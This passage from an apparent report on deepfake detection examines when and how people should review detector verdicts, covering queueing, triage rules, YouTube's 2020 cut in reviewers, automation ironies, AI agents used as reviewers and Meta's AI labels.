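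Learning to defer needs a record of reviewers' decisions on items whose true status is known. Madras and colleagues suggest that data from many reviewers could stand in for data about a particular one. The record would still go out of date as new generators appeared, because reviewers who were good at spotting older fakes may miss newer ones.

### A day's flags

The platform from the earlier example checks one million items a day and flags 29,300 of them, of which 9,500 are fake. If each review takes two minutes, reviewing every flagged item takes about 977 hours a day. If each person spends six hours of a shift reviewing, the platform needs 163 people on duty every day.

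Suppose the reviewers are right 75% of the time, whether the flagged item is real or fake, and their decision is final.

| | Without review | With review of every flag |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes labelled as fake | 9,500 | 7,125 |
| Authentic items labelled as fake | 19,800 | 4,950 |
| Share of labels that are correct | 32% | 59% |
| Share of all fakes caught | 95% | 71% |

Review removes three quarters of the false labels but also releases 2,375 fakes the machine had caught. It cannot catch the 500 fakes the machine missed, because they never enter the queue.

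Whether this is an improvement depends on the costs. With *A* at 10 and *M* at 40, mistakes cost 218,000 a day without review and 164,500 with it. The reviewers' time adds 29,300 if *r* is 1, so review is worthwhile. If *r* is 4, their time costs 117,200, and the platform would do better to apply the machine's labels directly.

If a second person reviewed every flag that the first reviewer overruled, the share of fakes caught would go back up to 89%, assuming the two reviewers' errors were unrelated. But this would take another 574 hours a day, and only 51% of the labels would be correct.

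Reviewing only some of the flagged items would save more labour. Many of the 29,300 would have scores high enough to label without review, and some unflagged items with lower scores might be worth reviewing instead. The detector's flagging threshold and the edges of the review band are separate settings, though sending exactly the flagged items to reviewers combines them for convenience.

### Queues and delay

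If the platform had 150 reviewers on duty instead of 163, they could check 27,000 items a day, and the backlog would grow by 2,300 a day. After a month, the backlog would reach about 69,000 items, and a new item would wait two and a half days if reviewers took items in the order they arrived.

While an item waits for review, harm accumulates whether the item is visible or withheld. A fake that stays up gains viewers, and a genuine news clip that the platform holds back loses its value. If half the harm from a wrong decision occurs before the reviewer gets to the item, review can prevent at most the other half. With *r* + *h* still at 2, the band of items worth reviewing then narrows from 0.05–0.80 to 0.10–0.60. If three quarters of the harm occurs during the wait, reviewing even the best candidate only breaks even.

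Lykouris and Weng (2024) studied this problem mathematically in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*. They cite Facebook's 2023 figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer. They say platforms typically use two fixed thresholds, removing posts above the higher one, keeping posts below the lower one and sending the rest to people.

They identify two faults in this practice. First, an average score can hide very different kinds of uncertainty. For example, a type of post that is always mildly harmful may sit near the threshold but gain little from review, because every such post deserves the same decision. A type that is usually harmless but occasionally terrible may be worth reviewing even though its average is far from the threshold. Second, fixed thresholds don't adjust to how busy reviewers are. On a busy day, posts enter the queue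 faster than reviewers can clear them, and on a quiet day, reviewers sit idle while the machine makes mistakes they could have caught.

Under their alternative, the machine estimates how much harm per hour its own decision on a post is likely to do and multiplies this by how long people will keep viewing the post. It sends the post for review only if this expected harm, suitably weighted, is larger than the number of similar posts already waiting. The threshold for review therefore rises when reviewers are busy, much as raising *r* from 1 to 4 narrowed the band above.

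Lykouris and Weng compare each policy with an ideal one that has the same limited staff. The shortfall from this ideal can grow in proportion to how long posts stay in circulation if the machine decides everything or people review everything. Under their rule, it grows at most with the square root of that time. If posts circulated 100 times as long, the shortfall might grow 100-fold under the two simple policies but only about tenfold under theirs. Their rule also did better in simulations than rules that ignore congestion.

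In the model, a reviewer always discovers the truth, which is optimistic for deepfakes. If reviewers often get a type of item wrong, sending those items to the queue is worth less than it is in the model. The advice to make the thresholds depend on the length of the queue doesn't rely on reviewers always being right, though.

### Which cases to open first

An organisation with a fixed staff may only want to know which tenth of its items to check. Many organisations run several detectors on each item. *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (Bernardino and Aparicio, 2026) found that starting with the items on which the detectors disagree can work badly.

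One way to order the review queue is by the entropy of the detectors' average score, a measure of uncertainty that is highest at 50% and falls towards zero as the average approaches 0% or 100%. Another is to use only the disagreement between detectors. In simulations with 3 to 50 detectors, where reviewers could open 10% of the cases, ordering by disagreement showed them a smaller share of the machine's errors than ordering by entropy did. The gap was 13 to 65 percentage points across all 40 settings.

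If three detectors all give a clip a 50% chance of being authentic, they agree completely but can't tell whether it is. If they give another clip 99%, 99% and 60%, they disagree, but the verdict from their 86% average is probably right. Ranking clips for human review by disagreement puts the second clip first, even though the first is more uncertain. The entropy of the average prediction includes both the disagreement between detectors and the average uncertainty within each one, so ranking by disagreement alone ignores the uncertainty within each detector.

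Adding detectors doesn't fix the method. In the paper's mathematical model, a larger group makes it easier to recognise unusual items on which detectors' scores vary widely. But averaging more scores also cancels more of that variation, so knowing that an item is unusual reveals less about whether the group's verdict is wrong. This extra information shrinks at least in inverse proportion to the number of detectors.

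Bernardino and Aparicio tested only simulated detectors, whose errors were partly independent. Real detectors often miss the same fakes, as the three classifiers did when they all missed every HeyGen image. Neither disagreement nor entropy is likely to help with those images. Entropy also treats false labels and missed fakes as equally serious, so an organisation that considers one worse than the other should instead order its queue by how much harm review is expected to prevent.

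*Conditional Uncertainty-Aware Political Deepfake Detection with Stochastic Convolutional Neural Networks* (2026) notes that few studies of deepfake detectors have systematically tested whether uncertainty scores are higher for wrong verdicts than for correct ones. Buyers of a product that promises to escalate "uncertain" cases should ask for that test.

### Confident mistakes on unfamiliar fakes

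Sending low-confidence cases to a human works if the detector's confidence is low when it is wrong. But detectors often misclassify fakes from a new generator with high confidence, because they label an image real by default when it lacks the traces they learned, as *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (2026) explains.

Thakur, Li and Stamp (2026), in *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift*, measured the effect on paintings. They trained five detectors on human art and on images from two older generators, then tested them on 10,000 images from a newer one, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They generated these images from descriptions of real paintings so that the subjects and styles would match. The best detector missed 0.3% of fakes from the older generators but 43% of those from the newer one. The other four missed between 44% and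 58% of the newer fakes.

The best detector's false alarm rate stayed at or below 0.3%, so its flags were still almost always correct in a test where half the images were fake. An organisation that checked only flagged items would not have noticed that the detector was missing fakes. Scores for the new fakes had shifted downwards, so some would have fallen within a review band, but any that scored close to zero would have been accepted as human paintings.

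Given one new fake and one human painting, the detector still scored the fake higher about 97% of the time, so lowering the threshold would have caught many of the fakes it missed. *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* proposes a similar correction that doesn't require retraining, but someone first has to notice that the scores have shifted.

Some researchers have tried to build detectors that recognise unfamiliar material and abstain. In *Detection of AI Generated Images Using Combined Uncertainty Measures*, Yumlembam, Issac and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on real photographs and images from one generator, Stable Diffusion, then tested it on images from other generators. A simple version abstained when the detector's probability was too close to 50%. Another combined several measures, including how far an image was from the training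 examples and how much the answer changed when parts of the network were randomly switched off.

| Test images | Wrong verdicts withheld (probability) | Wrong verdicts withheld (combined) | Correct verdicts withheld (probability) | Correct verdicts withheld (combined) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 97% | 100% | 1% | 33% |
| Midjourney | 33% | 87% | 14% | 48% |
| GLIDE | 30% | 88% | 12% | 51% |
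| VQDM | 9% | 55% | 6% | 38% |

Half the images in each set were real photographs. The simple rule looks almost perfect on familiar material, but the detector made only about 34 mistakes on that set, and the researchers chose the rule's cut-off using the same images. On the sets for the other three generators, the rule let through 67% to 91% of the detector's mistakes.

The combined measure was much better at withholding wrong verdicts, but it also withheld a third of the correct ones on familiar material. At that rate, the platform with one million uploads would send reviewers about 330,000 items a day, or 11,000 hours of work. Yumlembam and colleagues consider the extra caution acceptable because the withheld fakes can help retrain the detector. That is reasonable in a laboratory, but few review teams could handle that many items.

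The same experiments show that the share of errors caught isn't enough to judge an abstaining detector. In a version built on a different network, one uncertainty measure withheld 100% of the wrong verdicts on Stable Diffusion images, but also 100% of the correct ones. Deshmukh and colleagues recommend reporting coverage, the share of items a system decides, alongside its accuracy on those items. A detector that is 99% accurate on the 20% of images it decides may be less useful than one that is 95% accurate on nearly all of them.

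### Reach and possible harm

A platform can also choose cases by how much harm a mistake could do. It might send a human reviewer every clip that passes 100,000 views, or every clip that appears to show a candidate during an election, whatever the detector's score. This can catch scores that are high-confidence but wrong, including those for fakes from a generator that wasn't in the detector's training data.

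In the cost rule, a larger audience raises *A* and *M*. It also raises *h*, because a reviewer's mistake reaches more people. The cost of the reviewer's time stays the same. The table shows which values of *p* justify a review if harm is proportional to audience size.

| Audience | Reviewers available (*r* = 1) | Reviewers scarce (*r* = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the usual size | None | None |
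| Usual size | 0.05 to 0.80 | 0.125 to 0.50 |
| Ten times the usual size | 0.03 to 0.89 | 0.035 to 0.86 |

When reviewers are scarce, the band shrinks a lot for ordinary clips but hardly changes for widely seen ones. Clips with a tiny audience never justify a review at these costs, however uncertain the machine's result is. Because the rule uses audience size only as a convenient stand-in for harm, it would work badly for something like a fake intimate image or a cloned voice in a fraudulent call, where reaching one person may do serious damage.

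Triggers based on reach have other weaknesses. Most popular clips are authentic, so reviewers will spend much of their time confirming that authentic clips are authentic. A trigger based on views already counted also fires only after much of the harm has happened. Predicting reach from the poster's follower count or the speed of early sharing would allow earlier review, but the prediction will sometimes be wrong.

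Lykouris and Weng's rule combines the two approaches by multiplying the expected harm of the machine's decision by the time a post will stay in view. This works well when the estimate of harm is accurate, but if the detector is wrong with high confidence, the estimated harm is almost zero, and the product may be small even for a post with a large audience. A platform therefore needs at least one trigger that doesn't depend on the detector's score.

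### Sampling the items nobody flagged

A random sample of unflagged items also ignores the score, and is the only one of these methods that can show how many fakes the machine misses overall. On the platform, a sample of 3,000 from a day's 970,700 unflagged items would take 100 hours to check and would contain 1.5 fakes on average. If the sample contained none, the platform could be 95% confident only that the machine missed no more than about 970 fakes a day.

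Such a sample is better at revealing a sudden change. If a new generator produced half of all the fakes and the detector missed 43% of those, as in the test on paintings, the average number of missed fakes in the sample would rise from 1.5 to about seven.

Ordinary reviewers are not accurate enough for this work. A reviewer who wrongly rejects 25% of authentic items would label about 750 of the 3,000 items fake, which would hide the one or two actual fakes. Auditors would need to check each suspected fake against evidence from outside the file, so the audit would take well over 100 hours.

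An organisation can learn more from the same amount of review by sampling some groups more heavily, for instance items just below the threshold or items with a large audience. It then has to weight the results, so that a fake found among items with a one-in-ten chance of selection counts as ten fakes. Every item needs some chance of selection, including those the detector scores as certainly authentic.

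Samples also supply training data. Lykouris and Weng point out that a platform learns the truth only about posts that people review, so a system that reviews only what it already finds doubtful will keep learning about the same kinds of post. They propose a priority queue for posts whose labels would most improve future decisions, limited to one post at a time so that it doesn't use up the reviewers' capacity.

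Amazon Augmented AI (A2I), a service from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers both kinds of trigger. Customers who use it with Rekognition, Amazon's image analysis program, set up a workflow that specifies the conditions for human review and the team that does it, according to AWS's *Reviewing inappropriate content with Amazon Augmented AI*. One condition sends an image to a person when the program's confidence in a label falls within a chosen range. The other sends a random percentage of images, which customers can set from 0.01 to 100.

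Used alone, a sampling rate of 1% would send people 10,000 random items a day on the platform. If the customer also requires the confidence condition, the service samples only from cases with the chosen level of confidence, so reviewers don't see the detector's confident misses. The ready-made version for Rekognition looks for adult or violent images, not fakes. For an authenticity detector, a customer would have to use what AWS's *Use Cases and Examples Using Amazon A2I* calls a custom task type, and write the program that starts each review.

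AWS closed A2I to new customers on 30 July 2026 and plans no new features, though existing customers can keep using it, according to AWS's *Using Amazon Augmented AI for Human Review*. The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk* reports that Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, closed to new customers on the same day.

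## What is gained and lost when human review can be left out?

Rules for choosing which cases to review assume that a reviewer is available. An organisation could also run the same detector with no reviewers, or hold every verdict until a person approves it. The table compares optional review with these two designs.

| | No review | Optional review | Mandatory review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Seconds | Seconds, unless somebody opens the case | Every item waits for a person |
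| Staff | None for individual cases | As many as the organisation chooses to pay | Enough for every item |
| Consistency | Same file, same verdict | Depends on whether anyone looked | Depends on who looked |
| Privacy | No reviewer sees the file | Reviewers see some files | Reviewers see every file |
| Disturbing material | No reviewer sees it | Reviewers see selected cases | Reviewers see all of it |
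| Accountability | The organisation and its vendor | Often unclear | A named reviewer, fairly or not |
| Known errors | Those that outsiders report or tests reveal | Also those that reviewers find in the cases they open | Potentially most, if reviewers look carefully |

### Speed, cost and consistency

On the imaginary platform with one million uploads a day, reviewing every verdict for two minutes would take about 33,000 hours a day. That would require roughly 5,600 people on duty, compared with 163 for the flagged items alone. A broadcaster that clears 40 clips a day would need 80 minutes of one person's time. Mandatory review is easy for the broadcaster and infeasible for the platform, even if they use the same detector.

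Hiring more reviewers may not help for long where anyone can submit material. In *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on institutions such as patent offices, Naito (2026) calculates that if the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the staff delays overload by only 2.6 years.

A conventional detector usually gives the same file the same score until the vendor updates the detector. People's judgments vary much more, as the crisis-video experiment showed. But a detector's mistakes are consistent too, so if it misses one clip from a new generator, it may miss ten thousand. Reviewers with different weaknesses would probably catch some of them. Optional review can be the least consistent design, because two identical clips may get different treatment if a reviewer has time to open only one.

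### Privacy and disturbing material

The victim of a fake intimate video or a journalist protecting a source may not want a stranger to watch the file. Privacy also limits where reviewers can work. When offices closed in early 2020, platform companies said contract moderators couldn't work from home for privacy and legal reasons, according to *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)*. But leaving out reviewers doesn't guarantee privacy, because an online detector still sends the file to someone else's server.

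The same report describes moderation as traumatic for the people who do it. Reviewers who check authenticity may have to watch a killing closely to decide whether it happened. When review is optional, they see fewer files, but those files may be more disturbing on average, since customers are likely to refer the most alarming ones. Blurring the picture or muting the sound would reduce distress, but it could hide evidence, such as a cloned voice.

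The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, acknowledges that human moderation causes serious social harm and doesn't scale. It still calls human moderators indispensable because automated tools often get the context of posts wrong.

### What an organisation can know about its errors

A detector's log contains scores and verdicts, but not whether each item was really fake. Without reviewed cases, the organisation can count how many items the detector flags and very little else. Let *π* be the share of items that are fake, *s* the share of fakes the detector catches, and *q* the share of authentic items it wrongly flags. The share of all items it flags is then

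*f* = *π* × *s* + (1 − *π*) × *q*.

The organisation knows *f* but not the other three numbers. On the imaginary platform, which flags 29,300 of a million uploads, *f* is 2.93%. A perfect detector would flag the same number of items if 2.93% of uploads were fake, and so would a worthless one that flagged 2.93% of authentic items on a platform with no fakes.

This is also why a stale detector is hard to notice. In the earlier example, a new generator makes half of the fakes and the detector misses 43% of that half, so daily flags fall from 29,300 to 27,400. They would fall by the same amount if the detector were working as well as ever and people had uploaded about a fifth fewer fakes. A manager looking at a chart of daily flags might well report that fakes were declining.

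Engineers can test the detector on fresh output from each new generator without reviewing live cases. This would show that the detector misses 43% of one generator's images, but not how many of those images reach the platform or how many genuine uploads it wrongly flags. To estimate those numbers, someone has to determine which uploads in a sample from the platform are authentic.

Even then, reviewers need enough time. Naito points out that an institution can respond only to the errors it detects. Suppose 10,000 verdicts a week include 500 mistakes, and reviewers find 80% of them, recording 400 and missing 100. If the volume doubles, the same staff might find only 40% of 1,000 mistakes. The weekly error report would still show 400 mistakes, but reviewers would now miss 600.

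Optional review also makes the detector's error rate harder to estimate, because nobody chose the reviewed cases to be representative. If customers mostly open verdicts that look wrong, the share that reviewers overturn will be much higher than the detector's overall error rate. Reviewing a random sample avoids this bias, so an organisation has good reason to keep that sample when it cuts most of its human review.

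### YouTube's reduction in human review

In 2020, YouTube suddenly had to do without many of its reviewers. This was a natural experiment, a real-world change that can be studied a little like a planned one. It affected moderation in general, including violence, nudity and child safety, not authenticity decisions specifically.

YouTube normally uses software to flag potentially harmful videos for people to review. According to its *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), reviewers clear millions of flagged videos every quarter. When the pandemic led YouTube to start sending review teams home in March 2020, it let the software remove more videos without review and accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety. Limiting removals to what the remaining reviewers had time to check would have left more harmful videos online.

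| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.6 or 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Removals appealed | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | About 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* gives the lower figure for first-quarter removals, and Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* gives the higher one. With either figure, users appealed just under 3% of removals in both quarters, but their appeals succeeded twice as often in the second. YouTube restored about 14 of every 1,000 removed videos that quarter, up from about seven in the first.

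The total number of wrongful removals is much harder to estimate. The 161,000 reinstatements are roughly a minimum. If the removals that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, the total would be about 5.6 million, or 35 times as many. That is probably far too high, since people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal, but the appeals data can't narrow the range.

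The comparison also can't isolate the effect of losing reviewers, because YouTube lowered its standard for removal at the same time. The first quarter already included some weeks of reduced review, and people stuck at home may have uploaded different kinds of videos. The removal and appeal figures don't measure the main benefit YouTube wanted, which was the harm prevented by the extra removals.

YouTube sensibly stopped issuing strikes, its formal penalties against a channel, for videos removed without human review unless it was very confident in the decision. It also assigned extra resources to appeals. An organisation that checks authenticity could similarly use an unreviewed "fake" verdict to add a warning label but not to suspend an account.

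By September, the company was bringing reviewers back. Its chief product officer, Neal Mohan, told the Financial Times that the machines couldn't be as precise as humans (Tubefilter, 2020). According to Google's *Transparency Report*, a later quarter had 9.1 million removals, and senior reviewers who hadn't made the original decisions reinstated about 13% of appealed videos.

The number of removals alone would not have shown the change in accuracy, because removals can rise with worse decisions, more rule-breaking or better detection. Google's *Transparency Center* reports 20.7 million removals in the second half of 2025, an average of over 10 million a quarter, which is not far below the 2020 record.

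### The case for optional review

Optional review lets one system serve users with different needs. With the same detector and provenance checks, a platform can apply most verdicts automatically and a court's examiner can study every exhibit. Each organisation can then use its reviewers' time on the cases where review helps most.

The evidence partly supports leaving out human review. Reviewers can make a good detector's results worse, and many items aren't worth reviewing. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, similarly concludes that too much human involvement could make a government decision worse if the algorithm is trustworthy and the decision needs little individual discretion.

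But this is mainly an argument for choosing cases well, and an organisation can do that without making review optional. It could require its system to send a person every item in a set range of scores, every widely seen clip and a random sample. Most items would still go through without review, so the organisation would keep most of the savings, but staff could not skip the selected cases. Optional review would let them skip those too, which was useful when YouTube's offices closed but is harder to justify in normal conditions.

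### The case against it

The main worry is that an organisation will stop reviewing cases when money is tight but keep advertising that human review is available. Buyers and the public would then trust the system more than they would if they knew no one was reviewing its decisions.

Review is likely to weaken under pressure. Naito cites research on US patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. Meta's general moderation is a current example. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that employees described "skeleton teams" with as little as half their former staff. *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that users who appeal a wrongful ban often reach another AI.

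Meta replied that its newer AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and find 10% more violations. If so, replacing reviewers may have improved the average decision. The systems could still do poorly on the nuanced and non-English posts that employees complained about. Meta also needed somebody to establish the right answers for a set of test cases before it could make the comparison.

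Green makes the best-known argument that human oversight can reassure people without protecting them. Green examines 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms, and finds that people mostly cannot do the checking the policies expect of them, and that the policies then make faulty algorithms look safe to adopt.

Police in London who oversaw a live facial recognition system judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several US jurisdictions, by contrast, often overrode risk scores, typically to detain people whose scores favored release. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, then answered critics by calling it only a "second opinion" that a person would review.

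Not all of this applies to decisions about authenticity. Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions that nobody can check at the time, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, whereas a reviewer with a suspicious photograph can look for the original. Green also cites a study of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. The article shows that agencies used human oversight to defend their algorithms, but it doesn't measure how much the public believed the agencies.

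The critique also applies to mandatory review, perhaps more strongly. A rule that restricts only "solely" automated decisions gives an organisation a reason to hire someone to approve everything. This reviewer would appear in the records for every case and so look more reassuring than an optional reviewer who opened one case in twenty.

Green doesn't recommend simply removing the human. Before using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify it in writing and show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review the document, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. A private company selling a deepfake detector could probably come closest to this by publishing tests of how well the detector and its reviewers perform together.

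### Lost skill

An organisation that makes review optional usually assumes that its staff could take over if the machine failed. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on factories, power plants and aircraft, explains why they may not be able to. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to people, who typically watch the machine and step in when something goes wrong. But skills fade without use, and the situations in which the machine fails are often the ones that need the most skill.

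Bainbridge suspected that automated plants of the time were "riding on" the skills of operators who had once run them by hand. Later operators would not have that experience. Similarly, a newsroom might start with an experienced picture editor checking the detector's results, and ten years later have a successor who has only ever agreed with them.

Monitoring is difficult even for a skilled person. Bainbridge cites research showing that people can keep watching a display for only about half an hour when very little happens on it. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. It is also contradictory to install a machine because it does the job better than people and then ask people to check its work.

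This last point is weaker for media than for a chemical plant. Reviewers can help without being better than the detector overall, and they can often spend an hour on a case, whereas a plant operator may have minutes. Fading skill seems a more serious problem, especially because generators change so quickly that even reviewers who practise may be using old fakes.

Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Media reviewers could similarly judge some recent items with known answers every week, without seeing the detector's verdict. Bainbridge warns against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. An organisation should therefore tell reviewers which items are tests, at least afterwards, so that they don't mistake planted errors for real ones.

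*The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends Bainbridge's idea to the usual remedies, including training, which can also worsen the problem they are meant to solve. For example, a training course based on last year's glitches might make reviewers more confident when judging fakes that no longer have them.

### Who takes the blame

When a machine's mistake causes harm, people often blame the person nearest to it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that an operator who takes the blame protects the technology.

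One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct reading of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers mostly reported human error, although the operators had acted on misleading information.

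Something similar could happen to an optional reviewer. Suppose a broadcaster airs a fake that its detector had marked "authentic", and the records show that an editor could have opened the case. If the editor had 300 cases to check that shift and saw only the word "authentic", the blame belongs mainly to whoever designed the job. But the company could still blame the editor by saying that they were trained and had the opportunity to review the clip.

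Elish discusses public blame, mainly in the United States, and doesn't claim that courts would assign liability in the same way. Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and journalists and plaintiffs blamed the machine or its manufacturer. Elish notes that these facts emerged slowly and that the technicians had no way of seeing the fault. People seem more likely to look for an editor to blame when a fake is broadcast live than when a detector wrongly flags photographs for months.

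Removing the reviewer would mean that no reviewer could be made a scapegoat, which is a real advantage. It wouldn't necessarily make anyone else accountable, because a company can also blame the computer. It would be fairer to keep the reviewer and record what they could see, how long they had and whether they were free to disagree.

### Putting another AI in the reviewer's place

An AI reviewer could provide a second opinion in seconds and spare employees from watching disturbing material. Li, Bongini and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on image detectors in *Dissecting Agentic Forensics*. They ran every image through seven detectors, each designed for certain kinds of manipulation, such as swapped faces or wholly generated pictures. This creates many false alarms, because a face-swap detector may give a high score to a landscape.

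For each detector, an AI agent examined the image, the score and a short description of what the detector was for, and decided whether to keep its result. Another agent, the judge, weighed the remaining results against the image and gave the verdict. The researchers tried different AI models in these roles. The table shows results on 100 manipulated and 100 authentic images from sources that none of the detectors had trained on.

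| Arrangement | Manipulated images caught | Authentic images cleared |
|---|---|---|
| No agents: flag the image if any detector does | 100% | 7% |
| One agent doing both jobs (Gemma 4) | 96% | 37% |
| Separate auditors and judge (Gemma 4) | 95% | 47% |
| The same auditors with a stronger judge (GPT-5) | 86% | 82% |

The agents greatly reduced false alarms, and using a better judge helped more than dividing the work. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so current models would probably do better. But the stronger judge missed 14% of manipulated images instead of 5%, and it based its verdict on the wrong detector for another 14%. The starting point was also very poor. The researchers kept every detector's threshold at 0.5 to isolate the effect of the agents, so the study doesn't show how much a higher threshold alone would have helped.

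Even the best arrangement wrongly flagged 18% of authentic images. On a platform where 1% of images were manipulated, fewer than one in twenty flags would be correct. The study had no human reviewers for comparison.

An AI reviewer may also defer to the detector, as people do. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) studied this in software security, a useful though loose analogy. AI models looked for vulnerabilities in code using notes in the style of an automated analysis tool. Some notes falsely indicated that the code contained a necessary safety check, and others falsely indicated that a check was missing.

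False assurances reduced the share of real vulnerabilities that models found by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same code. False warnings never significantly reduced accuracy, and they improved it for two models, apparently because the models looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. Telling models to be sceptical didn't reliably help. When models verified each note in a separate step and were then shown which notes had failed, accuracy under false assurances rose by 12 points for one model. The gain for another was smaller and could have been due to chance.

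In both studies, AI reviewers were fairly good at dismissing false alarms. The code study suggests that they may be much worse at questioning a verdict that nothing is wrong, which for a deepfake detector would mean accepting "authentic" verdicts on fakes. Images could be harder still, because a model can check a claim about a line of code by reading the line, but a fake photograph may contain nothing visible that contradicts a detector's low score. Asking the AI to judge the image before it sees the detector's verdict might help, but neither study tested that on images.

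An organisation also can't learn from an AI reviewer how often its final verdicts are wrong. Naito points out that any fallible system used for checking needs to be checked itself. Someone still has to compare a sample of decisions with the truth.

### Records that make optional review checkable

If a vendor says that people can review its verdicts, evaluating that claim requires records of whether they do. The organisation running the system should record who may switch review off. Each time someone does, it should also record the reason, the kinds of items affected, and the start and end times. An auditor could then find the verdicts issued during an election week when nobody was reviewing and check some of them.

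The record should also show how many "fake" and how many "authentic" verdicts people opened, and how the system chose them. A reviewer can open a case without examining it, so the record should include the time spent and the information on the reviewer's screen. If a reviewer skipped a case, the record should show what the system did with it.

The share of verdicts that reviewers overturn is useful but easy to misread. A low share could mean that the detector is accurate or that reviewers approve everything. A high share could mean that the detector is poor, that the system is good at finding its doubtful cases, or that reviewers are overturning correct verdicts. To tell these apart, somebody has to recheck a random sample of both the verdicts that reviewers overturned and those they let stand.

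In an invented example, people review 5,000 of a month's 100,000 automated verdicts and overturn 600. Careful rechecking suggests that 75% of the overturned verdicts were wrong, as were 5% of the 4,400 that reviewers left unchanged.

| Among the 5,000 opened verdicts | Number |
|---|---|
| Machine errors that reviewers corrected | 450 |
| Machine errors that reviewers left in place | 220 |
| Correct verdicts that reviewers made wrong | 150 |

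Review reduced the machine's errors in these cases from 670 to 370, so it was worthwhile, at least if all errors are equally harmful. If only 40% of the overturned verdicts had been wrong, reviewers would have corrected 240 errors and introduced 360, but the organisation would still have reported overturning 12% of the verdicts they opened.

The people who recheck cases shouldn't know what the machine or the reviewer decided. Organisations should also keep the individual case records, because summary figures can be wrong. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* lists many corrections to YouTube's published data. Google revised the number of reinstated videos for the third quarter of 2023 from 31,183 to 26,483 because of bugs in the reporting system.

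## How do large platforms divide the decision between machines and people?

Large platforms publish few records as detailed as these, but their help pages, statistics and disputed cases show roughly where people take part in decisions. According to YouTube, its software acts alone only when its confidence is high, a trained reviewer checks most flagged videos before YouTube acts on them, and a person handles every appeal. That describes all of YouTube's moderation, including violence and nudity. Decisions about authenticity are often made differently, in some cases without any employee seeing the item.

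### Meta's three labels

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, uses three labels for manipulated media. The only detailed public account of them is in the rulings of the Oversight Board, an outside body that hears appeals against Meta's moderation decisions. Meta is bound by the Board's rulings on individual posts but not by its recommendations. The table is based on the Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026).

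| Label | What triggers it | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Info | Metadata from an AI tool in a still image, or the poster's own disclosure | Software, or occasionally policy staff |
| High Risk | Reliable signs of digital creation or alteration, and a particularly high risk of misleading the public about something important | In-house policy staff only |
| High Risk AI | The same, with reliable signs that AI was involved | In-house policy staff only |

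When someone uploads a still image, Meta's software looks for the metadata that many AI generators write into their files. If it finds any, it adds the AI Info label without human review. The metadata is easy to strip out, and if someone has done so, the image gets no label.

The software can't label video and audio by itself, so Meta requires users to label realistic AI-made content, such as a scene of people walking around a market or a song with AI vocals. Someone posting a fake to deceive people is unlikely to label it. Meta may penalize users who don't label such content, but the Board learned that Meta does this only after repeated failures, and only when a case has reached its specialist staff.

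Meta doesn't reliably mark even the images and videos its own AI tools produce. The Board cites a study in which only some of them carried provenance records and received labels.

The automatic label is still very common. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* reports that over 29 days in October 2024, people saw it on more than 360 million items on Facebook and 330 million on Instagram. Facebook recorded over 380 billion views of the label but only about 26 million actions such as clicking to learn more, or roughly one for every 15,000 views. These figures measure how widely Meta applied the label, but not how often it was correct or how many AI-made items had no label.

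### Real photographs "made with AI"

The label's first version, in May 2024, read "Made with AI". Photographers soon complained that it appeared on real pictures. Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, a case study that Meta submitted, explains that minor AI edits were enough to trigger the label. Data Phoenix's *Meta modifies its media labeling strategy* notes that it was unclear whether every affected photograph contained such an edit.

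When a picture had been edited with an AI tool, the software read the metadata correctly, but the label's wording was wrong. A photographer who used an AI tool to remove a speck of dust had not made the picture with AI. A human reviewer applying the same label under the same rule would have made the same mistake.

Meta changed the wording to "AI Info" that summer and later made the label less prominent on items that AI had only edited. Tech Edition describes the second change as an attempt to separate adjusted pictures from fully generated ones. With the new wording, fewer people are accused of faking their photographs, but viewers also learn less from the label. A retouched portrait and a fabricated image of a missile strike can both be labelled "AI Info", and very few viewers click to find out more.

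### Reports that never reached a reviewer

The High Risk labels are meant for cases like the invented missile strike. A person must decide to apply one, so a deceptive video has to reach the right staff before it can be labelled.

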